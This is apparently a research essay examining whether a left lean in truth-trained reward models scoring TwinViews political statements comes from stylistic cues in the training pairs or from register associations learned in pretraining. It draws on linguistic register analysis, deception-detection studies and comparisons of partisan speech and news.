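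Nine pairs are less than 0.1% of TwinViews. Even if the team picked them at random, a phrase missing from all nine statements on one side could still occur in more than a quarter of that side's statements in the full dataset. Counting phrases across all 13,855 pairs would take minutes and answer the question, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

If the sample is representative, it could explain why the baseline's scores on FEVER weren't clearly related to the reward models' lean. A classifier might rely heavily on "refused to" when judging claims about film directors, but the phrase adds nothing to the score of a statement about clean energy that lacks it.

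A neural model might extend a penalty learned from "refused to" and "incapable of" to other words for opposing or diminishing something, because its internal representations group words by meaning. Five of the nine right-leaning statements contain such a verb: "undermine", "reduce", "distort", "discourages" and "minimized". Only one left-leaning statement does, and it is about reducing traffic congestion and air pollution. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give some reason to expect this kind of transfer. They compared reward models that have an added scoring layer with ones that compute a score from the probabilities of the individual words. The models with the added layer usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers more accurately, because they depended less on the exact words.

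This broader cue of denial or opposition is the most promising version of the training-pair account. It would fit the fact that truth-trained models often give the lower score to the side that opposes whatever a topic names. The n-gram baseline would also fail to detect it, since "undermine" and "refused to" have no words in common.

But comparing the datasets raises a difficulty for this explanation. FEVER and the generated facts would teach a model to penalise denial, while TruthfulQA would teach it to reward denial. Since all the models scored the same political statements, those trained on TruthfulQA should have leaned the opposite way from those trained on FEVER. Yet only one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset failed to lean left, so at least two of the three models trained on each dataset leaned left.

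Style in the training pairs could still explain the lean if models trained on TruthfulQA learned some other cue that happened to favour the left, such as a penalty for sweeping language. The team print two false TruthfulQA answers that begin with "All Canadians" and "Everyone on the East Coast", and the false statements in FEVER and the generated facts often contain "only", so a penalty for overstatement would apply across all three datasets. In the printed TwinViews pairs, though, "all" occurs in two left-leaning statements and no right-leaning ones, while "only" occurs in one right-leaning statement. This small sample gives no reason to think that such a penalty would favour the left.

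### SciQ as a natural control

SciQ offers a more direct test because its true and false statements hardly differ in style. In the printed pairs, the two statements differ only in the answer. In one pair, the ozone layer protects the earth "from uv radiation" in the true statement and "from pollution" in the false one.

How the dataset was built makes such matches likely. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, selected paragraphs from 28 science textbooks and paid people to write questions about them, with answers of up to three words. Their filter favoured plain declarative sentences and rejected any with modal verbs, personal pronouns such as "I" and "you", or absolute wording such as "never" and "nothing". A second group of workers supplied the wrong answers, helped by suggestions from a program trained on wrong answers from real exams. The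 program compared each candidate with the right answer for part of speech, length and word frequency, among other things, so wrong answers tend to be the same kind of expression as right ones.

The effect on a reward model follows from the rule that training moves the weights of the added layer in proportion to the difference between the two representations. Let d be r(true) − r(false). The derivative of the loss, −log σ(d), with respect to d is −σ(−d), so a training step of size η changes the score of any other text, with representation h′, by

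η × σ(−d) × h′ · (h(true) − h(false))

So a science pair affects a political statement's score only to the extent that the statement's representation aligns with the difference between the pair's true and false sentences.

Suppose a representation consists of just two numbers, one for how much a text sounds like a textbook and one for how well its terms fit together. The true sentence has the values (0.9, 0.8) and the false one (0.9, 0.2). With both weights at zero, d is 0 and σ(−d) is 0.5. If η is 1, the weights move by 0.5 × (0, 0.6) = (0, 0.3). The model now gives higher scores to texts whose terms fit together. The weight on sounding like a textbook stays at zero because both sentences score 0.9 on it, and more pairs of the same kind won't change it.

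In a real model the weights begin at small random values, so the textbook register might start with a slight reward or penalty. That would push the lean in different directions in different runs rather than producing a consistent left lean.

On the training-pair account, SciQ should therefore produce little or no lean, yet at least two of the three models trained on it leaned left. This is stronger evidence against the account than the n-gram baseline's result on the same dataset, because a baseline trained on SciQ learns almost nothing it can apply to political statements. Every word that the true and false sentences share has a log ratio of about zero, and the other words are mostly scientific terms, which seldom occur in political statements.

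The argument has two weaknesses. First, the calculation treats the representations as fixed, although truth training also changed the layers beneath the score. Each weight still moves according to the difference between its effects on the two scores, but the cancellation is no longer exact. Second, a language model processes each word in the context of the words before it, so an early wrong term changes the representation of everything that follows, including words the two sentences share.

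The more serious weakness is that a wrong term can make a sentence sound less like a textbook. One of the printed falsehoods begins with "protective energy from a warm cola", and another describes a statement as "considered a valid", which isn't grammatical. No textbook would contain either. In the two-number example, suppose the wrong term lowers the first value of the false sentence from 0.9 to 0.7. The weights then move by 0.5 × (0.2, 0.6) = (0.1, 0.3), so the model now rewards the textbook register. A political statement with a value of 0.9 for that register would score 0.05 points more than one with 0.4, other things being equal.

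The size of this effect depends on what the base model has learned about how textbooks read, so the training-pair account is close to the pretraining account. One could reduce the effect by keeping only the SciQ pairs in which the untrained Pythia model gives the true and false sentences about the same probability. The ozone pair might qualify, since "protects the earth from pollution" is false but fluent. If models trained only on such pairs leaned left as strongly as before, awkward wording in the false sentences would not be the cause.

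## How registers follow institutions, and how far they signal reliability

The pretraining account can be right only if reliable sources resemble one another in wording and differ from most other text. Otherwise, a base model could not have learned to link a register with reliability. Linguists have good methods for measuring this, and their results show much more clearly that institutions write alike than that register is connected to truth.

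### Measuring a register

The standard method, multidimensional analysis, comes from Douglas Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Biber measured 67 grammatical features in a collection of British speech and writing and condensed them into six dimensions, as Grieve and Woodfield describe in *The Language of Fake News* (2023).

In the first step, a program labels the words of each text by part of speech and counts features such as nouns, contractions and past-tense verbs. It then converts the counts into rates, for example per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable.

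The next step, factor analysis, explains correlations between features by a small number of hidden variables, or factors. For example, texts with many contractions tend to have many pronouns and fewer long words. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, normally between −1 and 1. If there were only one factor, the correlation between two features would be the product of their loadings. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, ran such an analysis on essays and encyclopedia entries. On the first factor, nouns had a loading of −0.93 and verbs of thinking and feeling had a loading of 0.66. That factor alone would produce a correlation of −0.93 × 0.66 = −0.61, so texts with more nouns would usually contain fewer of these verbs.

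Linguists then interpret each factor by asking what its features are useful for. Biber and Egbert list contractions, first- and second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, hedges and questions at the positive end of Biber's Dimension 1. They list nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives placed before nouns at the negative end. People in conversation have little time to build long noun phrases, so they add information a piece at a time with pronouns and verbs. A writer with time to revise can pack the same information into fewer words. Biber therefore named the dimension "involved versus informational production".

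To score a text, one expresses each rate as a distance from the average for the whole collection, measured in standard deviations, and then adds or subtracts:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

dimension score = Σ z(positive features) − Σ z(negative features)

Here is the calculation for Dimension 1 with only four features and invented rates per 1,000 words. The z value follows each rate in brackets:

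| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Conversation | News report | Academic article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 15 | 20 | 45 (1.5) | 3 (−0.6) | 1 (−0.7) |
| "I", "we", "you" (+) | 40 | 40 | 100 (1.5) | 16 (−0.6) | 8 (−0.8) |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 140 (−1.0) | 228 (1.2) | 200 (0.5) |
| Prepositions (−) | 110 | 25 | 85 (−1.0) | 120 (0.4) | 140 (1.2) |
| Score | | | 5.0 | −2.8 | −3.2 |

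For conversation, the sum is 1.5 + 1.5 − (−1.0) − (−1.0) = 5.0. Biber's full list of features gives larger numbers but a similar order of registers. Lecture slides from the National University of Singapore's *CS 5244* (2004) reproduce Biber's scale, which puts face-to-face conversation at about 35 and academic prose and news reports both at about −15.

So two registers that many people associate with reliability have nearly the same score on Dimension 1. They should differ more on Dimension 2, which separates narrative from other text, because news reports recount events and quote people, which requires past-tense and communication verbs. Newspaper editorials also score low on Dimension 1, at about −10, close to the news pages. A low score is typical of carefully edited institutional prose, whether it reports a fact or argues for a policy.

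Single political statements are too short for this method, and Grieve and Woodfield left out even articles under 300 words. One contraction in a 13-word statement is a rate of 77 per 1,000 words. In the table above, that would give a z value of 3.1, twice the value for conversation. But together, the statements on each side of TwinViews probably contain well over 150,000 words, enough to compare the two sides on all of Biber's dimensions.

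### Registers on the web

Much of the text in pretraining comes from the web, which didn't exist when Biber collected the original texts. Biber, Egbert and Davies point out in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* that an ordinary web search reveals little about the register of the pages it finds. Their project sampled pages from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Egbert, Biber and Davies explain in *Developing a bottom-up, user-based method of web register classification* that ordinary web users, not linguists, classified the pages. The users followed a decision tree of questions about each page's situation and purpose.

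The resulting scheme has eight general registers, including narrative and opinion. CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, divides them into about 30 narrower ones. News reports, for example, are a kind of narrative.

Many pages do not fit into one register. In *Register Variation on the Searchable Web*, the users' answers led to several hybrid categories in addition to the eight general ones. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) describes CORE and similar collections in Finnish, French and Swedish. All four allow several labels per document and have a separate class for documents whose register the annotators could not agree on. Because each combination of labels is rare, the study groups all documents with more than one label into a single class.

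Such mixtures complicate the idea that a base model learns "the register of reliable sources" as a category. A campaign group's page on housing may be written like a government report but be meant to persuade. CORE's label for pages of roughly this kind is "informational persuasion", which is relatively infrequent in the English collection but among the four most common labels in the other three. The political statements in TwinViews similarly use impersonal, noun-heavy sentences to support a position. A model that had learned to associate such sentences with informative pages might treat these statements as informative too.

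### How a way of writing comes to stand for an institution

Wording can vary for social reasons as well as the functional ones Biber describes. The linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha uses "enregisterment" for the process by which people come to recognise a set of linguistic forms as typical of a certain kind of speaker and to value those forms accordingly.

Agha's main example, in *The Social Life of Cultural Value* (2003), is Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England. It began as the speech of a small, privileged group. From the eighteenth century on, pronunciation guides, novels and popular magazines taught a much wider public to hear it as the accent of educated people, though most of that public never acquired it. In the twentieth century, BBC announcers read the news in this accent, so listeners could also associate it with authoritative information. That association came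 from who used the accent and where people heard it, since the accent itself didn't make the news more accurate.

The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert argues in *Variation and the Indexical Field* (2008) that a linguistic feature rarely has a single social meaning. Its indexical meaning, which is what it suggests about the speaker beyond the literal content, can be any of several related things. A crisply pronounced "t" at the end of a word can make an American sound educated and careful, but also prim or annoyed. Written phrases probably work the same way. "It is necessary to address" a problem may suggest expertise to one reader and bureaucracy to another. If a base model learns social meanings at all, it presumably learns them from the documents in which a phrase occurs, and the phrase may have different social meanings in different documents.

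GPT-3.5 wrote both halves of each TwinViews pair in the same situation, with the same amount of time and for the same user. Functional pressures like those Biber describes therefore can't explain a difference in register between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Any such difference would have to come from the social associations of each side's language, or from the claims themselves, since some claims are easier to state impersonally than others.

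Outside TwinViews, social background can also make truth and style appear connected. Grieve and Woodfield observe that professional journalists are probably better educated, on average, than people who post on social media. The two groups would write differently even if both always told the truth.

### True and invented stories by one reporter

To find out whether truth itself affects wording, one has to hold the institution constant, and preferably the author too. Grieve and Woodfield found an unusual opportunity in Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who resigned in 2003 after fabricating stories. The newspaper's own investigation identified which articles were fraudulent. Grieve and Woodfield compared 36 of these with 28 genuine ones that Blair wrote in the same six months, using 49 of Biber's features. These were among the clearest differences:

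| Feature | Median in true articles | Median in fabricated articles | Size of difference (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 4.84 | 4.68 | 0.56 |
| Nouns per 100 words | 32.5 | 30.0 | 0.49 |
| Nouns like "detention", per 100 words | 2.45 | 1.91 | 0.47 |
| Emphatic words, per 100 words | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Present-tense verbs per 100 words | 2.02 | 2.63 | 0.36 |

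Cliff's delta compares every true article with every fabricated one. It is the share of pairs in which the true article has the higher value, minus the share in which the fabricated one does. The table omits the sign. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.56 for average word length means the true article has longer words on average in 78% of pairs.

Of the 49 features, 28 exceeded 0.147, the conventional threshold for a small effect. That is less impressive than it sounds. Grieve and Woodfield used no significance tests, arguing that they had analysed every eligible article rather than a sample. But if one shuffled the labels "true" and "fabricated" at random among m true and n fabricated articles, the standard deviation of Cliff's delta would be

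√((m + n + 1) / (3mn)) = √(65 / 3024) ≈ 0.147

So about 15 of the 49 features would pass the threshold by chance. The biggest differences are much too large to be due to chance, since 0.56 is nearly four times the standard deviation.

Topic could also explain the differences, because every article on the families of soldiers in Iraq was fabricated. Grieve and Woodfield therefore repeated the comparison with only the 45 articles on the Washington sniper attacks. All 28 features still differed in the same direction, but only 14 remained above the threshold.

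Grieve and Woodfield interpret the pattern as a difference in density and conviction. Blair was inventing stories under time pressure, so he had less time to write compactly and fewer details to report. Denser articles would also have required more invention. In the true articles, he more often named who did what and predicted what would happen next. The most striking difference was that he used "says" 56 times in the fabricated articles, mostly to introduce quotations, and only once in the true ones, where he normally used "said".

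These differences occur within a single register. Grieve and Woodfield stress that all the articles are dense, as newspaper writing usually is, and that the fabrications got past the newspaper's editors. A reward model that had learned to recognise newspaper prose would presumably score most of the fabricated articles highly.

Grieve and Woodfield also doubt that falsehood itself has a style. A deceiver has a different purpose from an honest writer, and purpose affects wording. But someone who is honestly mistaken has the same purpose as someone who is right, so there is no obvious reason for their sentences to differ. Many of the false answers in TruthfulQA are sincerely held misconceptions. On this reasoning, the negation cue in that dataset reflects its creators' choice of questions more than falsehood in general.

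### Fraudulent science

Scientific fraud offers a test with many authors. In Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, the data were 253 papers that journals had retracted for fraudulent data and 253 unretracted papers, matched by journal, year and keywords where possible. Guessing would be right half the time. Classifiers that used different kinds of evidence achieved the following:

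| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word sequences and small fragments of sentence structure | 76.0% |
| Single words | 71.7% |
| Words expressing cause | 58.4% |
| Connectives such as "therefore" | 58.3% |
| Hedges | 54.1% |
| Pronouns | 52.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 45.3% |

The first two results may not show that fraud has a recognisable style, because many of the words most strongly associated with it were technical terms. Braud and Søgaard suspect that the classifiers had overfitted, learning peculiarities of these papers. If several fraudulent papers came from one laboratory, for instance, the name of a protein it studied could identify them. The more abstract features, which are closer to register, were barely useful, and a classifier that used every kind of evidence did worse than the best one in the table.

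The few stylistic differences were small. Fraudulent papers contained fewer words of comparison, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. These figures may understate any real difference, since some of the unretracted papers could contain undiscovered fraud.

The same cue can also indicate truth in one situation and deception in another. Blair's fabrications were less dense than the true stories, whereas David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock, who assembled the collection of scientific papers, found more jargon and lower readability in the fraudulent ones. Blair wrote with more conviction when telling the truth. But in an experiment that Braud and Søgaard summarise, Rada Mihalcea and Carlo Strapparava found that words of certainty were a sign of deception in short statements about abortion, the death penalty and best friends. There doesn't seem to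 be a single truthful style that a model could learn from such evidence.

### Reliable institutions and true texts

News reports and academic prose have similar scores, which supports the claim that reliable institutions share a register, at least for information density. But texts in that register are true only to the extent that the institutions using it are accurate, and the register gives little help in telling a true text from a false one within the same institution. Grieve and Woodfield give a more consequential example than the Blair case. In 2002 the *New York Times* reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, presumably in its usual register, and in 2004 it apologised for its coverage.

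Collections of real and fake news show how a computer can learn the first claim as if it were the second. In one collection that Grieve and Woodfield discuss, fact-checkers rated over 90% of the material from mainstream outlets as true, but only about 50% of that from extremist websites. Suppose a classifier saw equal amounts of both and recognised nothing except the register of mainstream news. If it called everything in that register true and everything else false, its accuracy would be

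0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

It would be right 70% of the time without checking any facts, but it would accept every false mainstream story and reject every true story from the extremist sites.

The style explanation requires only this broad correlation between register and reliability across institutions. If base models learn from text in which carefully edited sources are more often right, register is a sensible basis for guessing what is true when nothing else is available. The weak results on fraud therefore don't count against the explanation. They do suggest that register would be a poor guide to the accuracy of a political opinion, because there it mostly reflects the author's education or employer.

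### The register of machine-written statements

GPT-3.5 wrote the statements in TwinViews, so the register of machine-written text affects how much style could contribute to the measured lean. Dentella and colleagues studied a closely related model, ChatGPT-3.5, in November 2023. They collected 50 argumentative essays by college students and the openings of 50 Wikipedia entries, then had ChatGPT write essays and entries on the same topics.

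The human essays clearly had more pronouns and verbs than the human Wikipedia entries, which had more nouns. When ChatGPT was told to write 1,000 words, its essays and entries were both close to the human entries on this scale of density. ChatGPT also had habits that neither human group shared, such as using abstract nouns very frequently, joining pairs of phrases with "and", and using few adverbs or passives. Eighteen of its 50 most frequent words were content words, such as "ethical", "individuals", "challenges" and "society", compared with only two in the human texts, "people" and "other".

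If GPT-3.5 wrote political statements in the same way, the left and right statements in TwinViews probably have equally encyclopedic grammar. The pair on paid family leave ("mandated by law" against "determined by employers") fits this, since both are impersonal, with no contractions or pronouns. In the formula for the left lean, p_L − p_R would then be close to zero for this register, so noun-heavy grammar could explain little of the lean. Any difference in register would have to be in something else, such as the choice of nouns.

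This is uncertain for two reasons. First, both statements in that pair use the passive, which ChatGPT tended to avoid in longer texts, so findings about essays may not apply to single sentences. Second, the uniformity depended on the prompt. When a shorter prompt set no length, ChatGPT's essays and entries differed clearly in their use of common grammatical words, though still less than the human ones did. The words "left-leaning" and "right-leaning" in the TwinViews prompt could likewise have led GPT-3.5 to imitate two different kinds of writer.

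## Whether the left and the right write differently on the same topic

The second link of the style explanation holds only if left-leaning political writing contains more of the register that truth training rewards, that is, if p_L exceeds p_R in the formula for the left lean. Because TwinViews pairs statements on the same topic, the difference also has to appear within a topic. A party that talks mostly about hospitals will use more medical terms than one that talks mostly about borders, but that wouldn't help it on a matched pair about immigration.

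Researchers have compared the left and the right mainly in politicians' speeches. They have found differences in wording, but most are small and some favour the right.

### Longer words and longer sentences

Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues (2019), in *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, analysed 381,609 European speeches. Most came from the British, German, Dutch, Spanish and Swedish parliaments between 1988 and 2015. The rest were Danish and Dutch party congress speeches, going back to 1945, and English-language speeches by European heads of government from 2007 to 2015. The team scored each speech with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

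grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Each party's election manifestos determined its position on two scales. The cultural scale covers issues such as immigration, traditional morality, and law and order, and the economic scale covers issues such as regulation and welfare.

Speakers from culturally conservative parties used simpler language in seven of the eight collections, the exception being the Danish congresses. When a party was one standard deviation more conservative, its speeches were 0.02 standard deviations simpler in Germany, 0.12 in Spain and a little over 0.2 among heads of government. If the scores follow a bell curve, a speech from a party one standard deviation more liberal than average will be more complex than a speech from a party one standard deviation more conservative than average about 51% of the time in Germany, 57% in Spain and 61%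 among heads of government.

Language complexity showed no consistent pattern on the economic scale. Left-wing members of parliament used more complex language in Britain, but right-wing members did in Spain and Sweden. These results fit the truth-trained models poorly, because the models lean furthest left on labour unions, an economic topic. They also lean right on the death penalty, and a preference for law and order counts as conservative on the cultural scale.

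When a speech was given affected its complexity far more than ideology did. Dutch congress speeches fell from about a grade 16 reading level in 1945 to about grade 7 in 2015. Schoonvelde and colleagues' regressions adjusted for time and for whether a party was in government, but not for topic. Their example compares a long sentence by Gordon Brown on world poverty with several short ones by David Cameron on a house-buying scheme.

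The journal, PLOS ONE, later attached an expression of concern to the article. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate’ paper gets lengthy expression of concern* (2022), the editors wrote that its conclusions "were overstated in light of the study's limitations". They reworded the cultural finding as something the results suggest and called for further studies with more measures of complexity. Schoonvelde and the coauthors agreed that other data should corroborate the finding.

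Like Biber's dimension scores, a Flesch-Kincaid grade means little for a single sentence, because one extra syllable in a ten-word sentence raises the grade by 1.2. The left-leaning TwinViews statement on paid family leave has 12 words and 19 syllables, which gives a grade of 7.8. Its right-leaning partner also has 19 syllables but only 10 words, which gives a grade of 10.7.

### Nouns

If truth training rewards the dense, noun-heavy prose of encyclopedias and news reports, it could favor the side that uses more nouns. Cichocka, Bilewicz and colleagues (2016), in *On the Grammar of Politics*, argue that conservatives use more because nouns make things seem stable and definite. For example, "Magda is an optimist" makes her optimism sound more permanent than "Magda is optimistic" does.

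In one study, 189 students in Warsaw completed ten sentences describing people, choosing either a noun or another part of speech for each. Social conservatism correlated at 0.16 with choosing nouns, which accounts for under 3% of the variation. In a similar three-sentence test in Arabic, given to young adults in Beirut, the correlation was 0.29. Economic conservatism had no clear relation to choosing nouns in either country. These two tests come closest to holding the claim fixed, since both endings say almost the same thing about the same person, but the sentences weren't political.

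The third study used 101 inaugural and State of the Union addresses by American presidents from 1933 to 2014. Nouns made up about 26% of the words in Republican speeches and 25% in Democratic ones. This difference is half a standard deviation, because the share of nouns varies little between speeches. If one speech were picked at random from each party, the Republican one would have the higher share about 64% of the time. The statistical test treated the speeches as independent, but only 13 presidents gave them, so one or two with unusual habits could produce a gap of this size. The analysis adjusted for the year and type of speech but not for its topics.

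Cichocka and colleagues also computed an index from tentative words, negations, conjunctions and words that draw distinctions. Republican presidents scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on it than Democratic presidents, though the evidence for this gap was weaker before the researchers adjusted for year and type of speech. Speeches that scored high on the index tended to contain fewer nouns, with a correlation of −0.38.

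People might associate both qualification and noun-heavy prose with a careful source, but a model that rewarded qualification would favour the Democratic speeches, while one that rewarded noun-heavy prose would favour the Republican ones. Anyone who explains the lean by style therefore has to specify which features truth training rewards before we can say which side would benefit.

### Words of evidence and words of belief

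A reliable source might also be recognisable by how it talks about knowledge. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) measured whether the language of about 8.4 million speeches given in the US Congress from 1879 to 2022 was closer to evidence or intuition. They compiled 49 keywords for evidence, such as "data" and "proof", and 35 for intuition, such as "believe" and "guess". A program represented every word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and used these to measure how close each speech was to each set of keywords. A speech's score is its standardised closeness to evidence minus its standardised closeness to intuition. When a passage that people rated as evidence-based is compared with one they rated as intuition-based, the evidence-based passage scores higher 79% of the time.

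For most of this period, the two parties' scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.78. Both have declined since the mid-1970s. A clear gap appeared in the 2021–22 session, when the median was −0.435 for Democrats and −0.753 for Republicans. If closeness to evidence and closeness to intuition were unrelated, the score's standard deviation would be about 1.4, and the gap would be a little over a fifth of that.

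That session is weak evidence of a lasting difference. The intuition keywords include "dishonest", "propaganda", "lie" and "fake news", so a speaker who accuses opponents of lying scores closer to the intuition end. Republicans then controlled neither chamber nor the presidency, and an opposition party has more reason to make accusations. Aroyehun and colleagues confirmed that the long decline remains when every topic counts equally, but they describe this check only for Congress as a whole, not for the gap between parties.

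Congress members' tweets show a similarly small gap. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) applied much the same method to nearly 3.9 million tweets from 2011 to 2022, but scored "fact-speaking" and "belief-speaking" separately. In the last four years of the data, Democrats averaged 0.009 for fact-speaking and Republicans −0.003. The reported changes over time imply that individual politicians' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the parties were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. For belief-speaking, the gap was under a tenth of a standard deviation, and Democrats were again slightly higher. Both parties' scores had changed since 2011–13 by much more than the gap between them.

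The parties differed more in how their wording related to the trustworthiness of their sources. Lasser and colleagues used NewsGuard, which rates sites for trustworthiness out of 100, to score the websites that the politicians linked to. Among Republicans, a 10% rise in belief-speaking predicted a drop of 12.8 points in the linked site's rating. Among Democrats, it predicted no clear change, although a different set of ratings showed a weaker effect in the same direction. A 10% rise in fact-speaking predicted a gain of 10.6 points for Republicans and 2.1 for Democrats.

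This suggests a variant of the style explanation that the simple formula leaves out. A base model trained on such text could learn that the language of personal belief is a bad sign mainly when a conservative uses it. Suppose 20% of the statements on each side use that language, and the model takes half a point off the right-leaning ones and nothing off the left-leaning ones. The left then gains an average advantage of 0.1 points, even though both sides use the language equally often. The model would be responding to stance as well as style. Nobody has tested whether reward models behave this way.

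*Who Refers to Science?*, by Wiesner, examines a related habit, citing science, in the parliaments of Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Italy and the United Kingdom. It used GPT-4o to classify 30,000 speeches given between 2018 and 2021. Between 5% and 11% of the speeches appealed to scientific evidence, depending on the country. The policy issue mattered most, with frequent appeals in debates on health and the environment and few in those on labour or the economy. Being in government raised the odds of such an appeal by about 37%. A party's position on the economic left-right scale had no significant effect by itself, but left-wing populists cited science most and right-wing populists least. Among other parties, those further to the right cited it slightly more often.

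This would predict almost no difference between an ordinary left statement and an ordinary right one. In *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) computed the evidence-minus-intuition score for the parliaments of Germany, Italy, Iceland, Poland and Turkey as well as the United States, but they used it to compare years and countries in a study of the health of democracies.

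### Partisan news against mainstream news

News outlets differ more than politicians, who all speak from within the same kind of institution. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2018) compares three groups of outlets, using 1,627 American articles from seven working days in September 2016. The mainstream articles came from ABC News, CNN and Politico. The others came from three extremely one-sided, or "hyperpartisan", outlets on the left and three on the right.

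The researchers trained classifiers on stylistic features, including function words, parts of speech, short sequences of characters, readability scores and paragraph length. They tested each one only on outlets it had not seen, so it could not succeed by recognising a publisher's habits.

A classifier based on style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, moderately better than a classifier based on topic words (0.74) or flagging every article as hyperpartisan (0.66). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged articles that were hyperpartisan (0.69 for the style classifier), with recall, the share of hyperpartisan articles that the classifier flagged (0.89).

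Left-wing and right-wing articles were much harder to tell apart. When the classifier sorted articles into left, right and mainstream, it labelled only 20% of the left-wing articles correctly and labelled more than half of them right-wing. Potthast and colleagues then trained a classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles and tested it on left-wing ones. It labelled 74% of them right-wing. When they trained a classifier on left-wing and mainstream articles instead, it labelled 66% of the right-wing articles left-wing.

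A method called unmasking confirmed the resemblance between left and right writing. A program repeatedly removes the features that best separate two groups of texts and measures how quickly its accuracy at telling them apart falls. Accuracy falls fast if the groups differ only in a few superficial habits, and it fell fastest when the program compared left with right.

For the style explanation, what matters most is how often each side passes for mainstream. One can work this out from the published results:

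| Style classifier | Left-wing articles classed as mainstream | Right-wing articles classed as mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between left, right and mainstream | 27% | 25% |
| Chooses between hyperpartisan and mainstream | 10% | 11% |
| Trained on mainstream articles and the opposite side only | 26% | 34% |

If truth training rewards the register of mainstream news, the first row gives a p_L − p_R of about 0.02. With the half-point reward assumed in the earlier examples, wording would contribute 0.01 points to the lean. The difference in the last row would favour the right, though that row compares two differently trained classifiers.

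The left-wing and right-wing outlets wrote alike but differed in accuracy. Of the articles with factual content, BuzzFeed journalists rated about 27% of the left-wing ones, 45% of the right-wing ones and 1% of the mainstream ones as mostly false or a mixture of true and false. Six left-wing and right-wing publishers over seven days can't represent the left and right in general, and a single site, Right Wing News, supplied more than half of the right-wing articles rated as a mixture.

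Classifiers based on style also failed to identify the inaccurate articles within the partisan press. The best one reached an F1 of 0.46, lower than the 0.56 from calling every article fake. This is consistent with the weak results on scientific fraud.

If the main divide is between mainstream and partisan writing, a reward for sounding mainstream would lower the scores of both partisan sides about equally. It could still produce a left lean, but only if people who write in the mainstream register hold left-leaning views more often than everyone else.

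### Partisan vocabulary and register

Many of the differences that a word count would detect between left and right signal a political side rather than a register, which depends on the situation of use. For example, Americans who want to abolish the federal tax on inheritances often call it the "death tax", while its defenders call it the "estate tax". "Congress should repeal the estate tax" and "Congress should repeal the death tax" have the same grammar, length and level of formality.

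Partisan terms can also be official ones. "Estate tax", the term the left prefers, is the name in American law, so tax forms, court opinions and textbooks use it. A model that had learned to reward the vocabulary of such documents would favour any text that used the term, including a conservative economist's argument for abolishing the tax. Some official terms are more common on the right, such as "alien", which American immigration law uses and conservatives use more readily than liberals do.

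The studies above measured different mixtures of vocabulary, register and content:

| Study | What the measure responds to | Kind of difference | Topic held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoonvelde and colleagues | Length of words and sentences | Register | No |
| Cichocka and colleagues, Poland and Lebanon | Choice of a noun over another part of speech | Register, in grammar only | Yes, but the sentences were not political |
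| Cichocka and colleagues, United States | Share of nouns | Register | No |
| Aroyehun and colleagues, Congress | Closeness to words of evidence or intuition | Vocabulary, and partly content | Not for the gap between parties |
| Lasser and colleagues | Closeness to words of fact or belief | Vocabulary, and partly content | Not for the party averages |
| Wiesner | Appeals to science | Content | Partly, since the analysis included the policy issue |
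| Potthast and colleagues | Function words, grammar, readability and character sequences | Mostly register | No, though all the articles date from the same days |

None of them compares left-leaning and right-leaning texts on the same political question using a broad set of register features. That would take multidimensional analysis, or something like it, on texts matched by topic.

Partisan vocabulary could produce some of the lean even without a difference of register. Lasser and colleagues' keywords are weak evidence for this. Words typical of Republican fact-speaking include "taxpayer" and "trade", while Democratic ones include "worker" and "climate". The truth-trained models favour the right on taxation and the left on labour unions, as one would expect if each side scored better on the subjects it discusses in factual terms. But these keywords mostly show what each party talks about,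 and they don't help explain the results on the death penalty.

### Who writes formal prose

A register can also acquire a political lean from the people who write in it, even if no one chooses it for political reasons. Academics and journalists produce a great deal of formal public writing. In the United States, Democrats have long outnumbered Republicans by a wide margin among professors, though the imbalance varies greatly between disciplines. The same is true among journalists who name a party, though many journalists call themselves independents.

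An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 political texts. Academics and journalists wrote 200 of them, all in a formal register, with 150 leaning left and 50 leaning right. Other people wrote the remaining 800 casually, and these divide evenly:

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formal texts by academics and journalists | 150 | 50 |
| Casual texts by everyone else | 400 | 400 |
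| Share in the formal register | 150/550 = 27% | 50/450 = 11% |

Here p_L − p_R is 0.16, and a reward of half a point for the formal register would add 0.08 points to the left lean. Yet within each group, left and right write exactly the same way, so a conservative professor is as formal as a liberal one.

The studies of politicians could not have detected a gap between all left-leaning and all right-leaning text on the web, because they compare people who share a profession. Two members of Congress give speeches in the same chamber under the same rules, whatever their party. Small differences between them are therefore compatible with a large gap across the web. Potthast and colleagues don't measure that gap either, since they treat the mainstream as a separate category and don't ask which way its articles lean.

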